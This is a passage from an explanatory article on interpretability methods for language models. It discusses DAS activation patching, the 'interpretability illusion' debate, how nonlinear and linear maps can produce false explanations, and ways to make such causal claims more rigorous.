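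The same thing seems to happen in GPT-2 Small. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for information about which name comes first in the John and Mary task. The table shows how much the right name's lead falls. A fall of more than 100% means that the model, on average, scores the wrong name higher.

| Where they patched | Whole vector | Learned direction | Learned direction, without the part that has no later effect |
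|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 47% | 14% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 124% | 141% | 128% |

Patching one direction within the MLP's activation cut the lead almost in half, but replacing the whole activation didn't reduce it at all. Removing the part of that direction that the MLP's output matrix discards eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks.

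### A dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that a model's activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction can include a component that those layers ignore.

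They demonstrate this with the third number in the toy network, which does carry the input. After they remove the ignored part of its direction, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction. But the output is 1.8 only because the remaining part of the direction is shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction then also gives 5, so the test can't separate the two directions in this network. The test is more informative in GPT-2 Small, whose MLP has 768 outputs instead of one.

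Wu and colleagues also note that patching the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only about 4% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter even if it doesn't change the answer alone, since three components that each remove half of the answer's lead would together reverse it. Another objection is that, in an experiment on factual recall, each direction was learned and tested on the same pair of facts. This objection is fair, because such a test shows only that some direction can produce the desired answer.

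The dispute is partly about what the experiment is meant to establish. Patching the MLP direction influences the output, which may be enough for someone who wants to control the model. But the result for the whole MLP is good evidence against the separate claim that the MLP carries the order of the names in a normal run.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS originally used rotations, which are linear, to convert a hidden vector into a new set of numbers. The experimenter swaps some of these numbers and converts the result back. A nonlinear map can do the same for information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

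Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom can make the test meaningless. If the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can
- different inputs always produce different hidden vectors
- some vector at each layer can produce each possible output
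- the network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in order

Roughly speaking, a complicated enough map can decode the input from its hidden vector, compute the algorithm's intermediate result, and return a new vector that produces the required output. The analyst then attributes the map's computation to the model, as in the direct explanation of the toy network.

In practice, the maps did better than the theorem requires. On the John and Mary task, nonlinear maps reached almost perfect interchange accuracy in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, the most complex map scored almost perfectly throughout training. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

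The maps did much worse on names that hadn't appeared in their training data. Sutter and colleagues therefore think generalisation should play a crucial role in these tests. They find the results for linear maps suggestive, but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard also emphasise generalisation and prediction. They connect the problem to an older one in philosophy, which is that under a loose enough definition of computation, almost any physical system counts as running any program.

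### Linear maps can mislead too

Requiring a linear map would rule out the direct explanation of the toy network, because no straight line separates the states (1, 1) and (0, 0) from (1, 0) and (0, 1). But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also support false explanations.

Their main example is the false claim that a subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Suppose a model stores gender as −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", and number as −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and that only number affects the verb. Patching from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" along a direction halfway between the gender and number axes changes the stored values from (−2, −1) to (0, 1). The model then continues with "are", as if gender had made the verb plural.

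The model uses the direction for number all the time, unlike the dormant pathway. But the map has joined that direction to an unrelated difference between the prompts. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature and found examples in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

The mistake is easy to catch in the gender example, because without a patch the model still writes "the woman is". It is harder to notice when the false explanation also predicts the model's normal answers. In the Dallas problem, DAS might find a direction that separates Texan from Californian cities and pushes the output from "Austin" towards "Sacramento", even if the model doesn't use that direction to look up capitals.

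### Making the claim harder to satisfy

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not have to be unique if people only want to predict or control a model. A claim that the model works out Texas before Austin needs more, because a direct association between Dallas and Austin would be an incompatible explanation. Several constraints would make such a claim more meaningful:

1. **Keep the map simple.** The analyst should choose a linear map in advance unless there is independent evidence that the model stores the state nonlinearly.
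2. **Hold out whole states.** If the analyst learns the map from cities in some states, it should also work for cities in others. A map that has memorised pairs of cities and capitals should fail.
3. **Repeat the procedure on a model with random weights.** If the map scores as well there, the score isn't evidence of anything the real model learned.
4. **Patch the whole vector.** If replacing all of it has no effect but one direction within it does, the direction may be using a dormant pathway. This check is less useful late in the residual stream, where the whole vector will usually carry the other prompt's answer.
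5. **Use the result in another question.** An analyst could learn the direction from questions about capitals and then test it on "The abbreviation of the state containing Dallas is". If the direction carries the state, replacing Texas with California should change the answer to CA. If it only pushes the output towards "Sacramento", the model should still answer TX or make some other mistake.
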